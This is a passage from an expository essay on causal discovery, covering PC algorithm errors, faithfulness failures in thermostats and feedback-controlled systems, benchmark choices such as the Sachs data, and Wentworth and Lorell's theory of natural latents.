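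If the algorithm had wrongly deleted the link between the first coin and the bell, the collider would have disappeared, and the links from the second coin to the bell and from the bell to the report would have lost their direction. An error about one pair of variables can therefore change an arrow between another pair. If the tests miss only one of the two coins' associations with the report, their results imply conflicting arrows at the bell, and the final graph can depend on how the program resolves the conflict. A version of the algorithm called PC-stable removes one source of this arbitrariness by updating the links used to choose conditioning sets only at the end of each round of tests.

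A stricter significance level keeps fewer false links but deletes more true ones, and a looser level does the reverse. Averin and colleagues note that no existing theory converts the error rates of individual tests into the probability that the finished graph is right.

### How many tests the problem requires

Fewer tests would mean less computation and fewer chances for error. In the worst case, the number of tests in the PC algorithm grows exponentially with the number of links at the best-connected variable. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) presents an algorithm whose number of tests depends instead on a smaller number, s, the size of the largest group of variables in which every pair is joined by a line without an arrowhead in the diagram of the equivalence class. In some graphs, s is only 2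 even though one variable has links to nearly all the others.

The algorithm saves tests by learning early which variables come before which. If the full causal order were known, one test per pair would be enough, because X causes Y directly only if they are dependent given all the other variables that precede Y. Franquesa Monés and colleagues also prove that any method based on independence tests needs at least 2ˢ − s − 1 tests. That is 11 when s is 4, but more than a million when s is 20. With fewer tests, some conditioning set inside the group remains untried, and a different equivalence class also fits all the results.

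On a data set with six variables from noise tests of aircraft wing sections, the new algorithm made 46 distinct independence tests, compared with 104 for the PC algorithm. But only the PC algorithm's graph was consistent with how the data were collected. The experimenters had set the wing's angle, so no other variable in the data should affect it. In simulations, the new algorithm was more accurate than PC on dense graphs and less accurate on sparse ones.

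### The Sachs data as a benchmark

Few real data sets come with a known causal graph, so many researchers have used the Sachs data to compare methods. They usually count how many arrows one must add, delete or reverse to turn a program's graph into the reference graph. But they don't all use the same reference. *Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data* uses 18 established connections. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* uses a graph with 20 arrows. Adding the two arrows proposed by the program of Sachs and colleagues to the 18 established connections also gives 20. Compared with that combined reference, the program's graph has only four errors (three missing arrows and one reversed), partly because the reference includes the two arrows it proposed. A graph with no arrows would have 20 errors.

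Researchers also use different parts of the data. *Identifying significant edges in graphical models of molecular networks* analyses only the 854 unperturbed cells, because perturbed cells follow other distributions. *Codiscovering graphical structure and functional relationships within data* uses a random sample of 2,000 cells from a set of 7,446. Its method first looks for linear and quadratic relationships and divides the 11 molecules into four separate clusters, whereas the graph by Sachs and colleagues has two. The only quadratic link, between Akt and PKA, is of a kind that partial correlation can miss. These differences in data make it hard to rank the methods by their results.

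The reference graph may be wrong. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* lists four doubts: the chemicals may act on more than their intended targets, the true network may contain cycles, unmeasured molecules may be common causes, and the accepted network disagrees with the measurements in places. *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* also treats the chemicals' effects as uncertain. Sachs and colleagues described the accepted network as a synopsis of signalling in mammalian cells that doesn't represent every cell type. So where a program's graph differs from the reference, the program's graph may be right about these T cells.

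### Choosing between methods

Simulated data avoid this problem because whoever writes the simulation knows the true graph, but that person also decides which assumptions hold. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) argue in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that the field has plenty of methods but no agreed way to compare their assumptions.

They begin with faithfulness, which most researchers treat as basic. An alternative, *covariance-faithfulness*, requires that a partial correlation be zero exactly when d-separation implies independence. It also identifies the equivalence class, and neither assumption implies the other. For example, let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be independent noise terms with equal variance and a distribution that isn't normal, and let

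X₁ = N₁, X₂ = X₁ + N₂, X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃.

Substituting gives X₃ = N₁ − N₂ + N₃. Two effects cancel, so X₂ and X₃ are uncorrelated and covariance-faithfulness fails. But X₂ and X₃ are still dependent, and faithfulness holds. Kugler and colleagues see no principled reason why one assumption became standard and the other stayed obscure.

They are also unimpressed by proofs that a method is *consistent*, meaning that it finds the right equivalence class given unlimited data. Anyone can make a program consistent by running a second, consistent program beside it and returning whichever graph scores better. *Uniform* consistency, which limits the error for all possible models at once, would be more useful, but it requires an assumption beyond faithfulness, such as a minimum strength for every true dependence.

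Their experiments compare three programs on simulated data with up to 50 variables and 1,000 observations. FLOP scores graphs using only correlations and variances, so it can't distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class and picks one at random. DirectLiNGAM can find every direction if relationships are linear and the noise isn't normal, because the prediction errors are independent of the cause only in the true direction. VarSortRegress assumes that variables later in the causal order have larger variances.

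| Simulated data | Result |
|---|---|
| Random graphs with few links | FLOP beats DirectLiNGAM |
| Chains without colliders | DirectLiNGAM beats FLOP, which finds the right links but guesses their directions |
| Random graphs with more links | FLOP gets much worse, DirectLiNGAM hardly changes |
| Noise close to a normal distribution | DirectLiNGAM fails, FLOP hardly changes |
| Chains with stronger effects | VarSortRegress improves, the other two hardly change |

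The first result is surprising because the data satisfied DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. FLOP did better because random graphs contain many colliders and so belong to small equivalence classes, which leaves few directions to guess. Testing only on random graphs would therefore make FLOP look good at finding directions. The ranking also depended on the measure of success. On one set of random graphs, FLOP had fewer wrong arrows, but DirectLiNGAM's graphs were better for choosing adjustment sets.

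Kugler and colleagues recommend that researchers vary each assumption gradually until a method fails, and publish where that happens. Yi, He and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, running 12 algorithms under eight violated assumptions in over 70,000 experiments. Methods that search for a graph by gradual numerical optimisation performed well under most of the violations, but not when the variables' scales changed.

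That result bears on a question that Kugler and colleagues leave open, which is why researchers try to remove patterns in the variances from benchmarks when such patterns could be a legitimate clue to causal order. One good reason is that variance depends on units. In flow cytometry, measured brightness depends on the antibody and dye as well as the molecule, and a brighter dye would change a molecule's place in the order of variances without changing anything in the cell. Kugler and colleagues mention a related measure that doesn't depend on units, and evidence that variances follow the causal order in some real data. But a biologist would need a reason to expect the same pattern in T cells before trusting a method that relies on it.

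## Causes that leave no correlation: a room with a thermostat

The PC algorithm deletes the link between any two variables that look independent. This is safe only under faithfulness, which requires every cause to be statistically associated with its effects. The weather and the heating together determine a room's temperature, but a good thermostat adjusts the heating to offset the weather, so the temperature is almost uncorrelated with either.

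### Which arrows disappear

Suppose that, in degrees Celsius,

indoor = outdoor + heating + disturbance,

heating = 20 − outdoor + error.

Heating here means the number of degrees by which the radiators warm the room. The disturbance stands for sunshine, visitors and open doors, and the error for random slips by the thermostat. Outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 5, the disturbance 0.5 and the error 0.1, and the three are independent. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

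indoor = 20 + error + disturbance.

Outdoor temperature no longer appears in the equation for indoor temperature, so the two are independent. Heating and indoor temperature share only the tiny error, and their correlation is 0.004. Among days with the same weather, that correlation rises to about 0.2. If someone switches the heating off, indoor temperature follows outdoor temperature. The standard deviation of indoor temperature rises from 0.5 degrees to 5, and its correlation with outdoor temperature rises from 0 to 0.995.

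The true graph has three arrows, outdoor → heating, outdoor → indoor and heating → indoor. Suppose the PC algorithm receives a year of hourly readings and treats them as independent. It deletes the link between outdoor and indoor temperature. It almost always deletes the link between heating and indoor temperature too, because their correlation is almost always below about 0.02, the threshold for significance in a sample of that size. The resulting graph implies that neither outdoor temperature nor heating affects indoor temperature.

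More data would replace this mistake with a different one. With about half a million readings, which would take 58 years to collect, the algorithm would usually keep the link between heating and indoor temperature. But outdoor and indoor temperature were independent when heating was not held fixed, so the algorithm would make heating a collider (outdoor → heating ← indoor). This graph wrongly implies that switching off the heating would not cool the room. It also fits every independence in the data, so no independence test on these three variables could reveal the error.

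Someone who knows the true graph can estimate the effect of heating correctly, because outdoor temperature is a valid adjustment set. Among days with the same outdoor temperature, each extra degree of heating goes with one extra degree indoors, which is the true effect. This estimate depends entirely on the thermostat's random errors. A perfect thermostat would supply the same heating on every day with the same outdoor temperature, and positivity would fail.

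### Why feedback makes the failure robust

Most real thermostats measure the room, not the weather. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, explains that a controller which only reacts to the influences it can sense leaves all the others unopposed, as the thermostat above does with the disturbance. A feedback controller instead changes its output in proportion to the gap between the target and the current value:

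rate of change of heating = k × (target − indoor).

Kennaway simulated a controller of this kind for 1,000 seconds against a randomly varying disturbance. In the room's terms, the variables with a direct causal link were almost uncorrelated. The correlation was 0.002 between heating and indoor temperature, and 0.043 between indoor temperature and the outside influences, which is indistinguishable from zero in a run of that length. Heating and the outside influences had a correlation of −0.999, although they had no direct causal link and the controller had no sensor for the outside influences.

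The first of those zero correlations holds for any k. With a constant target, the gap is proportional to the rate at which heating changes, and a quantity that stays within limits has no long-run correlation with its own rate of change. (The integral of x times its rate of change is half the change in x², which stays bounded as time grows.) The weather-reading thermostat, by contrast, needs careful calibration to produce a zero correlation. If it responded to the weather 10% too weakly, outdoor and indoor temperature would have a correlation of 0.7.

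Measuring most of the disturbance doesn't help much. In another simulation, Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured. The controlled variable was exactly the output plus the whole disturbance, but its correlation with the output plus the measured part was only 0.13. The controller kept the variable so steady that the unmeasured part of the disturbance varied about seven times as much as the variable did.

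Kennaway concludes that methods that require faithfulness cannot be applied to control systems. This seems too strong when readings are frequent enough. The simulated controller settles in about a hundredth of a second, and readings at shorter intervals would show the heating rising after each shortfall. Kennaway makes a similar point about the voltage and current of a capacitor, whose relationship is visible only over short intervals. But many data sets, such as annual economic statistics or those with a single measurement per cell, lack this detail.

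### Friedman's thermostat

In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Milton Friedman (2003) compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one. Prices depend on the quantity of money, output, and velocity (how often each dollar changes hands). Velocity rose to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and then fell. The Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year during the rise and raised it to 7.5% during the fall, and inflation stayed fairly low and stable. Someone who looked only at money and prices in those years might have concluded that money has no effect on prices.

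Friedman was praising the Federal Reserve. Another economist, Nick Rowe, gave the warning to statisticians in *Why there's so little good evidence that fiscal or monetary policy works* (2009). If a central bank uses everything it knows to make expected inflation equal its target, any remaining deviation is a forecast error. If the forecast is good, its errors are uncorrelated with everything the bank knew, including its own policy, so inflation will be uncorrelated with the policy that controls it.

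Rowe adds that clumsy policy would not help economists much. Suppose a thermostat always supplies 90% of the heating needed, with no random error. Heating and indoor temperature then have a correlation of −0.71, as if the radiators cooled the room. Because outdoor temperature still determines heating exactly, no regression can separate the effects of the two. Random errors in heating would make this possible, as they did in the first room, but Rowe assumes that policymakers respond only to the information they have.

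Changing the target is more informative. Turning the dial from 20 to 18 reduces the heating and cools the room by two degrees. One of Rowe's readers gave the Federal Reserve's decision around 1980 to bring down double-digit inflation as an example. Rowe agreed that such episodes are evidence, but warned that people may respond differently when they see the target change.

A commentary in The American Prospect extends Rowe's argument to election campaigns. A campaign might take a drastic step only when its candidate is already losing, so the step will be associated with defeat even if it was the best one available. In all these cases, a missing correlation is weak evidence against an effect. But it doesn't show that an effect exists, since a policy that did nothing could also be uncorrelated with inflation.

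### Genes that compensate for one another

Living things also keep many quantities steady. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) describes a gene A that affects gene C both directly and through gene B, and the two effects cancel. Suppressing A then leaves C unchanged. The thermostat example has the same graph, with A as the weather, B as the heating and C as the room temperature.

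In the T-cell experiments by Sachs and colleagues, Akt activity fell when they blocked one form of Erk but not when they blocked a second form. The second form may have no influence on Akt, or the first form may have made up for its loss. Blocking both would help to decide between these explanations. If Akt activity fell further than it did when only the first form was blocked, the second form must influence Akt.

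Kennaway recommends looking for compensation directly. Researchers do something that should change a variable. If the variable hardly changes, they suspect a controller and look for something else that changed to offset their action. This test easily shows that mammals control their deep body temperature, though finding out how they sense it is harder.

### The probability of an exact cancellation

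Researchers usually defend faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellation would be too great a coincidence. Let a be the effect of outdoor temperature on heating, b the effect of heating on indoor temperature, and c the direct effect of outdoor on indoor temperature. In a linear model, outdoor and indoor temperature are uncorrelated only if

c + ab = 0.

The values of a, b and c that satisfy this equation form a surface in the three-dimensional space of possible values, and a surface has no volume. So if a, b and c come from a smooth probability distribution, the probability that they fall exactly on this surface is zero, as Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*.

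For the thermostat, b and c are 1 and a is −1. The manufacturer chose −1 because any other value makes a worse thermostat. Mazaheri and colleagues argue that evolution also selects for values that cancel, and that cancellations unlikely in a randomly generated model are therefore very likely in real organisms.

A thermostat that comes close to −1 is enough to mislead anyone with limited data, although a defender of faithfulness could correctly reply that no factory achieves exactly −1.

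| Extra heating when it gets 1 degree colder outside | Correlation of outdoor and indoor temperature | Readings needed to detect it four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 degrees | 0.70 | 14 |
| 0.99 degrees | 0.10 | 820 |
| 0.999 degrees | 0.01 | 82,000 |
| 1 degree | 0 | no number is enough |

### Near-cancellation without a designer

Near-cancellation is common even when nothing selects for it. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, studied a stricter condition called *strong faithfulness*. It requires every correlation and partial correlation to exceed a threshold λ in absolute value, unless d-separation implies that it is zero. The parameter values that violate strong faithfulness fill layers with positive volume around the zero-volume surfaces where ordinary faithfulness fails.

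There are also many layers. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 sets of other variables to hold fixed, so up to 11,520 correlations could come out close to zero. Uhler and colleagues generated random ten-variable graphs where each variable was linked to two others on average, and drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1. At least one correlation fell below the threshold λ in nearly all the graphs when λ was 0.1, in about 90% when it was 0.01, and in about 70% when it was 0.001. A partial correlation of 0.01 isn't significant in samples smaller than about 38,000.

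The PC algorithm can miss strong effects as well as weak ones, because strong effects along different routes can add up to almost nothing. Uhler and colleagues found that excluding weak arrows helped a lot when the graph was a tree, where only one route connects any two variables and nothing can cancel, but hardly helped in dense graphs. If one variable affects eight others, which all affect a tenth, their formula implies that over 99.99% of the possible arrow strengths violate strong faithfulness at λ = 0.01.

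These percentages somewhat overstate the practical problem. A graph counts as a violation if even one of its thousands of correlations is too small, and that may make only one or two arrows wrong. The PC algorithm doesn't need all of those correlations, but counting only the ones it needs to find the links reduced the percentages only slightly. Real arrow strengths also may not be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Uhler and colleagues note that the problem would be worse if most were close to zero and milder if most were large.

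### Two switches and one heater

Causes can also leave no correlation when there is no second route to cancel the first. Suppose a heater has one switch by the door and another by the bed, wired so that it runs when exactly one of them is up. This is an *exclusive-or* relationship, like the one between two coins and whether they match. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the heater is independent of each switch taken alone, even though flipping either one always turns it on or off. The PC algorithm would therefore delete both links.

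This independence also requires the bed switch to be up exactly half the time. If it were up 60% of the time, the heater would run 40% of the time with the door switch up and 60% with it down. But a probability of one half can have an ordinary cause. Experimenters choose it when they assign treatments by tossing a coin, and a parent with two versions of a gene usually passes each on to about half of the children.

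Suppose a heater runs when an odd number of three switches are up. You would need to know the positions of all three switches to learn anything about whether the heater is running.

### Weaker assumptions

Some researchers have replaced faithfulness with weaker conditions. Kennaway discusses one called *triangle faithfulness*, which concerns only groups of three variables that are all linked to one another. If it holds, researchers can tell from the data whether faithfulness fails in other ways. However, the room's three variables form such a group and violate this condition. Their data also match a false graph perfectly, so a researcher could not detect the violation from them. Kennaway found the same in the simulated control systems.

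Another approach, from Soares and colleagues, doesn't rely on exact independence. Their *naturalness* assumption is that the strength of an association limits how strong the causal effect can be. Researchers learn the limit from randomised trials on similar problems, so the approach depends on judging correctly that those problems resemble the new one. In the room, one degree of heating has an effect of one degree, but the correlation is only 0.004. A limit learned from systems without thermostats would rule out an effect that large. Trials on other heated rooms would correct the limit, but a weak association would then be little evidence about the size of the effect.

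Combining several methods may help too. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) ran ten methods for time series about 30 million times under 33 kinds of violated assumption, including effects that gradually come closer to cancelling. The methods differed in which violations they tolerated, and combinations could be more robust overall. But methods can't compensate for one another if they all depend on the same missing correlation.

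### Testing several variables together

*High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) allows linked variables to look independent at first. It requires only that the dependence appears when some set of at most k other variables is held fixed, and that it remains when more are held fixed. Holding one other variable fixed is enough for the two switches, and holding two fixed is enough for the three switches.

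Each test network had three yes-or-no causes and one effect that followed the stated rule 90% of the time. Each sample had 100 observations. The scores below measure how well the method recovered each variable's Markov blanket, where 1 means it found every member and nothing else.

| The effect usually occurs when | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| an odd number of causes are present | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
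| exactly one cause is present | 0.28 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| all three causes are present | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Only the first rule violates faithfulness. The improvement in the other two rows comes from dependences that exist but are hard to detect with 100 observations, so testing variables together can also help when faithfulness only nearly fails.

The method should also help with the thermostat. Outdoor and indoor temperature are independent, but given the heating they have a partial correlation with a magnitude of about 0.2, which a test would usually detect with 200 readings. The method would then correctly include both outdoor temperature and heating in the Markov blanket of indoor temperature. It would not show which way the arrows point, because the blanket would be the same if heating were a collider. If the thermostat made no errors, outdoor temperature could be calculated exactly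 from the heating, and the conditional dependence would vanish.

Larger sets of variables need more data and time. On the benchmark network Insurance, with 5,000 observations, the best older method that Lee and colleagues report scored 0.70, compared with 0.71 for k = 1 and 0.73 for k = 2. On Barley, whose variables have many possible values, the corresponding scores were 0.34, 0.52 and 0.31. Raising k from 1 to 2 on Barley made the method less accurate than the older one and increased its running time from about one minute to more than five.

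### Intervening first

Mazaheri and colleagues propose using interventions to find the links as well as orient them. They assume only that changing a variable affects any child it reaches by a single route. Changing the weather must then affect the heating but need not affect the room's temperature.

Researchers could apply the method to the thermostat by putting the room inside a climate chamber. Changing the temperature outside the room changes the heating, and setting the heating by hand changes the room's temperature. From these results, the researchers infer that the outside temperature affects the room's temperature, directly or indirectly. To test for a direct effect, they fix the heating by hand and change the outside temperature again. The room's temperature now changes too, so they keep the direct arrow from outside temperature to room temperature. If the room were perfectly insulated,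 its temperature would stay the same and they would remove the arrow.

For linear models, this assumption fails only when an individual arrow is weak. In a ten-variable graph with ten arrows of random strength, it fails at most 10% of the time at a threshold of 0.01, compared with roughly 90% for strong faithfulness. The gap is large, although the two thresholds measure slightly different things.

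In simulations with ten variables and about 25 arrows, the method made around four errors when it could intervene on any number of variables at once and each intervention was very strong. When effects along different routes cancelled out, two other methods that rely on independence tests made 15 to 19 errors, while the new method recovered most of the graph. With weak interventions, the new method had no clear advantage. The comparison also favours the new method because it could add interventions on several variables at once, while the other two had only single-variable interventions.

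Setting a variable may be difficult outside a simulation. Kennaway points out that anyone who tries to fix a controlled variable must overpower the controller, or else they only add another disturbance. For example, a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder. Mazaheri and colleagues also assume no hidden common causes, and they had no real data set with enough interventions to test their method.

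Their method doesn't solve the two-switch problem either. If someone fixes the door switch up and the bed switch keeps changing at random, the heater still runs half the time. The first round of interventions would find no effect from either switch, and the later rounds only remove arrows. To see what the door switch does, one has to flip it while holding the bed switch still.

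## Finding a hidden variable that separates the others: categories and natural latents

Programs that learn causal graphs start with variables someone has already chosen. Conditional independence can also help people choose those variables. In *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a useful category is a variable we construct because it screens off a thing's features from one another. John Wentworth and David Lorell later added a second condition, under which people who model the same data separately must arrive at equivalent variables.

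### "Human" as a constructed variable

Yudkowsky considers five features of a thing: whether it speaks a language, has two arms and ten fingers, wears clothes, can be poisoned by hemlock, and has red blood. Each feature is evidence about the others. Something that speaks Chinese probably wears clothes. No single feature screens off the rest. If something wears no clothes but talks, it may be a nudist, so hearing it talk is still evidence that it has red blood.

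But once we know the thing is human, the features may be nearly independent. Someone who has lost a finger is no more likely than anyone else to be a nudist, and a nudist is no less likely to talk. We infer from the observed features that the thing is human, then use that category to predict the features we haven't observed. This is the naive Bayes model, with a category in place of the disease.

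Yudkowsky admits that the independence "usually isn't quite true". Suppose half the things someone meets are people and half are rocks. Two percent of the people are babies who can neither talk nor walk. Each of the others has a 99% chance of being able to talk and, independently, a 99% chance of being able to walk. Across all the people and rocks, the mutual information between talking and walking is 0.92 bits. Among people alone, it is still 0.09 bits, because learning that someone can't walk lowers the chance that they can talk from 97% to 33%. Averaged over people and rocks, 0.04 bits remain, so knowing the category removes about 95% of the association.

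Dividing people into babies and others would remove the remaining dependence. But real people differ in many other ways, and we could keep dividing until every person had their own category. A complete description of a thing makes all its features independent, because nothing about them remains uncertain. Screening off alone therefore gives us no reason to stop dividing. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether there was a simple mathematical criterion for whether a good central variable exists.

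### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) propose a criterion with two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of some data, and let Λ be a latent variable, one that the model contains but nobody observes directly.

- *Mediation:* the parts are independent given the latent variable, X₁ ⟂ X₂ | Λ.
- *Redundancy:* each part alone is enough to work out the latent variable, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

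A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Mediation alone allows Λ to contain too much, since an exact copy of X₁ would make the two parts independent. With only redundancy, Λ could contain too little, because even a constant can be worked out from either part. An example from Yudkowsky's essay meets both conditions exactly. X is a number from 1 to 8, Y is a number from 1 to 4, and all we know is that both are even or both are odd. We can work out this shared parity from either number, and once we know it, the numbers are independent.

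Most real cases are approximate. *Entropy* measures how far a part is from determining the latent variable:

H(Λ | X₁) = −Σ P(x₁, λ) log₂ P(λ | x₁).

The conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. It is zero when X₁ determines Λ. The error in mediation is the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

Suppose someone again picks at random between the 90% and 10% coins and flips the chosen coin in two separate runs. The runs are independent given the coin, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy depends on how long the runs are.

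| Flips in each run | Uncertainty about the coin after seeing one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 5 | 0.043 bits |
| 10 | 0.0027 bits |
| 20 | 0.00001 bits |

With ten flips in each run, the coin's identity is very nearly a natural latent. With one flip in each, it is not.

Temperature is a physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any reasonably large region gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed motions of molecules in two well-separated regions are almost independent.

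"Human" fails the redundancy condition if each feature is a separate part, because red blood alone doesn't distinguish a person from a dog. The condition is easier to meet with larger parts. An earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, also called *Natural Latents*, takes two random groups of 1,000 or more dogs. Either group is enough to estimate the general statistical properties of dogs, and given those properties, the dogs in one group give almost no information about the dogs in the other. The natural latent is therefore what people know about dogs in general.

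### Why a shared variable must pass through any mediator

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if a variable can be computed from each part alone, then every mediator, meaning a variable that makes the parts conditionally independent, also determines it. Let R be the variable computed from each part, with R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and let Λ be any mediator. For simplicity, suppose R is discrete.

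1. Fix a value λ of the mediator. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. For any value r, the probability that both functions equal r is therefore the product of their separate probabilities.
3. But both functions always equal R, so all three of these probabilities are P(R = r | λ). Hence P(R = r | λ) = P(R = r | λ)².
4. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Given λ, each value of R is therefore either certain or impossible, which means that λ determines R.

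Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem by manipulating graphs. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof with inequalities, an approach that also covers the approximate case. Part of the uncertainty about R given Λ disappears when we see X₁, and the rest is at most H(R | X₁):

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(R; X₁ | Λ) + H(R | X₁).

Given Λ, X₁ can give information about R only if it also gives information about X₂ or if X₂ leaves some of R undetermined:

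I(R; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₂).

Together, these give

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The uncertainty about R given the mediator is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They flip it 1,000 times and record whether heads or tails came up more often. A second run of 1,000 flips predicts that majority with an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits, because the two runs are likely to disagree only if the coin is almost fair. They count this error once for each run and conclude that the bias determines the majority to within 0.12 bits. But the first run determines its own majority exactly, so the limit is actually 0.058 bits.

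### Two people with different models

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but their models use different latent variables. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's, the theorem implies that Bob's variable determines Alice's. Bob's may also contain other information. If both are natural latents, each determines the other, so they differ only in how they label the same information.

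For example, Alice may think in terms of the two coins, while Bob's model has no coin but has some other variable that makes two runs of ten flips independent. The redundancy error for Alice's variable is 0.0027 bits for each run. Knowing Bob's variable would therefore leave at most 0.0054 bits of uncertainty about Alice's coin on average.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's variable must be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

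*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to AI. A neural network may predict the same data as a person while organising its internal calculations very differently, and researchers want to know which part of the network corresponds to a human concept. If the concept is a natural latent over some data, any set of internal variables that makes the parts of the data independent must encode it. The post adds that people's values concern things like friends and trees, so an AI system meant to follow those values would need to represent the same concepts. According to the post, most everyday concepts will probably need more complicated structures built from several natural latents.

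### When no natural latent exists

Exact natural latents are rare. An earlier mathematical post with the same title, *Natural Latents*, points out that if every combination of values has positive probability, the parts can have one only if they are independent. To see why, suppose f₁(X₁) could take two different values. Some combination of X₁ and X₂ would then make f₁ and f₂ disagree, so that combination must be impossible. The three cards with the same flip written on them, for which the intersection rule failed, do have an exact natural latent.

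*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects the two conditions to earlier work in information theory. In 1973, Gács and Körner measured how much information can be worked out with certainty from each of two variables alone. In 1975, Wyner measured the least information a third variable must carry about the two to make them independent. Mutual information always lies between these two measures, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

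| Pair of variables | Certain from either alone | Mutual information | Needed for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin flip and an exact copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same, but with a 1% chance that a new flip replaces the copy | 0 | 0.955 bits | 0.995 bits |
| One flip in each run of the 90% or 10% coin | 0 | 0.32 bits | 0.74 bits |

In the second row, a 1% chance of error is enough to reduce the first measure from 1 bit to zero, but an approximate natural latent survives. The original flip makes the pair independent, and the copy leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. The failure in the third row is more serious. Explaining the association between the two flips takes more than twice as much information as they share, and neither flip alone comes close to revealing which coin was used.

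Longer runs don't always solve the problem. If a coin's bias can be any number from 0 to 1, no finite run determines it exactly. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* therefore uses a more lenient measure of redundancy, which is how much a second run adds to what the first revealed about the bias. Doubling the number of flips halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information whether each run has a thousand flips or a million.

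The same post calculates how small the errors can be when the two parts have a joint normal distribution, as the readings of two thermometers might. The smallest possible value of the larger error, whether mediation or redundancy, rises to about 0.2 bits as the correlation approaches 1. At a correlation of exactly 1, this minimum drops to zero because the reading is then a natural latent.

These errors matter less when the parts share a lot of information. A run of 1,000 flips gives about 4.4 bits about the bias, and a run of a million gives about 9.4, so the half bit becomes a smaller fraction of the total. Two thermometers with a correlation of 0.99 share 2.8 bits. The two people's concepts would then agree on most of what they contain, though not to arbitrary precision.

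A coarser variable improves redundancy but weakens mediation. For example, the side that came up more often in one run of 1,000 flips is easy to predict from another run, but the two runs share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 bits remain shared once we know the majority side in one of them. A variable that is too precise can also weaken mediation. If Λ is the total number of heads in both runs, knowing it makes the runs completely dependent, because subtracting the heads in one run from the total gives the heads in the other.

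Different parts of a system may also share different things, so no single latent variable suits them all. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, surveyed in *Research directions in condensation*, allows a separate latent variable for each group of parts. In a set of animal photographs, one variable could contain what all the animals have in common and another what only the dogs have in common. A single natural latent is a special case. Allowing several variables seems closer to how people use categories, since "baby" and "human" are both useful.

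### How errors grow

The approximate theorem requires the initial errors to be small, and some versions enlarge them. In the earlier mathematical post's result for many parts, the bound on the error grows with the number of parts. Treating 1,000 die rolls as two parts of 500 avoids this growth.

A harder problem concerns latent variables that aren't functions of the data, such as the coin's true identity. If such a variable nearly satisfies the lenient conditions, does some function of the data nearly satisfy the strict ones? Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in 2025 in which the errors grew at most ninefold. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in it after about 20 hours of work, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. In August 2026, Lorell used language models to produce a new, computer-checked proof for the case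 of two parts. It limited the growth to a factor of 1,771, which others have since reduced to 96. Even at 96, a total error of 0.01 bits could grow to almost a full bit, so the result is useful in practice only for very small errors. Lorell expects the true factor to be about 2.

### Nearly the same predictions

The theorem about Alice and Bob assumes that they agree exactly on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. Real people and programs rarely agree exactly about anything, and Wentworth and Lorell show in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that close agreement isn't enough.

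Suppose someone sends a random message of a million bits through a channel. Alice is almost sure the output will be an exact copy, and Bob is almost sure it will be unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, but their natural latents differ by a million bits, because Alice's is the whole message and Bob's is empty.

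Several readers replied that Alice and Bob have very different beliefs, so we should expect them to use different concepts. This is a good reply to the example, because if they watched the channel carry a single message, one of them would immediately switch to the other's view. But accepting it means accepting that the measure of agreement was wrong, and a theorem for approximate agreement would need a better one.

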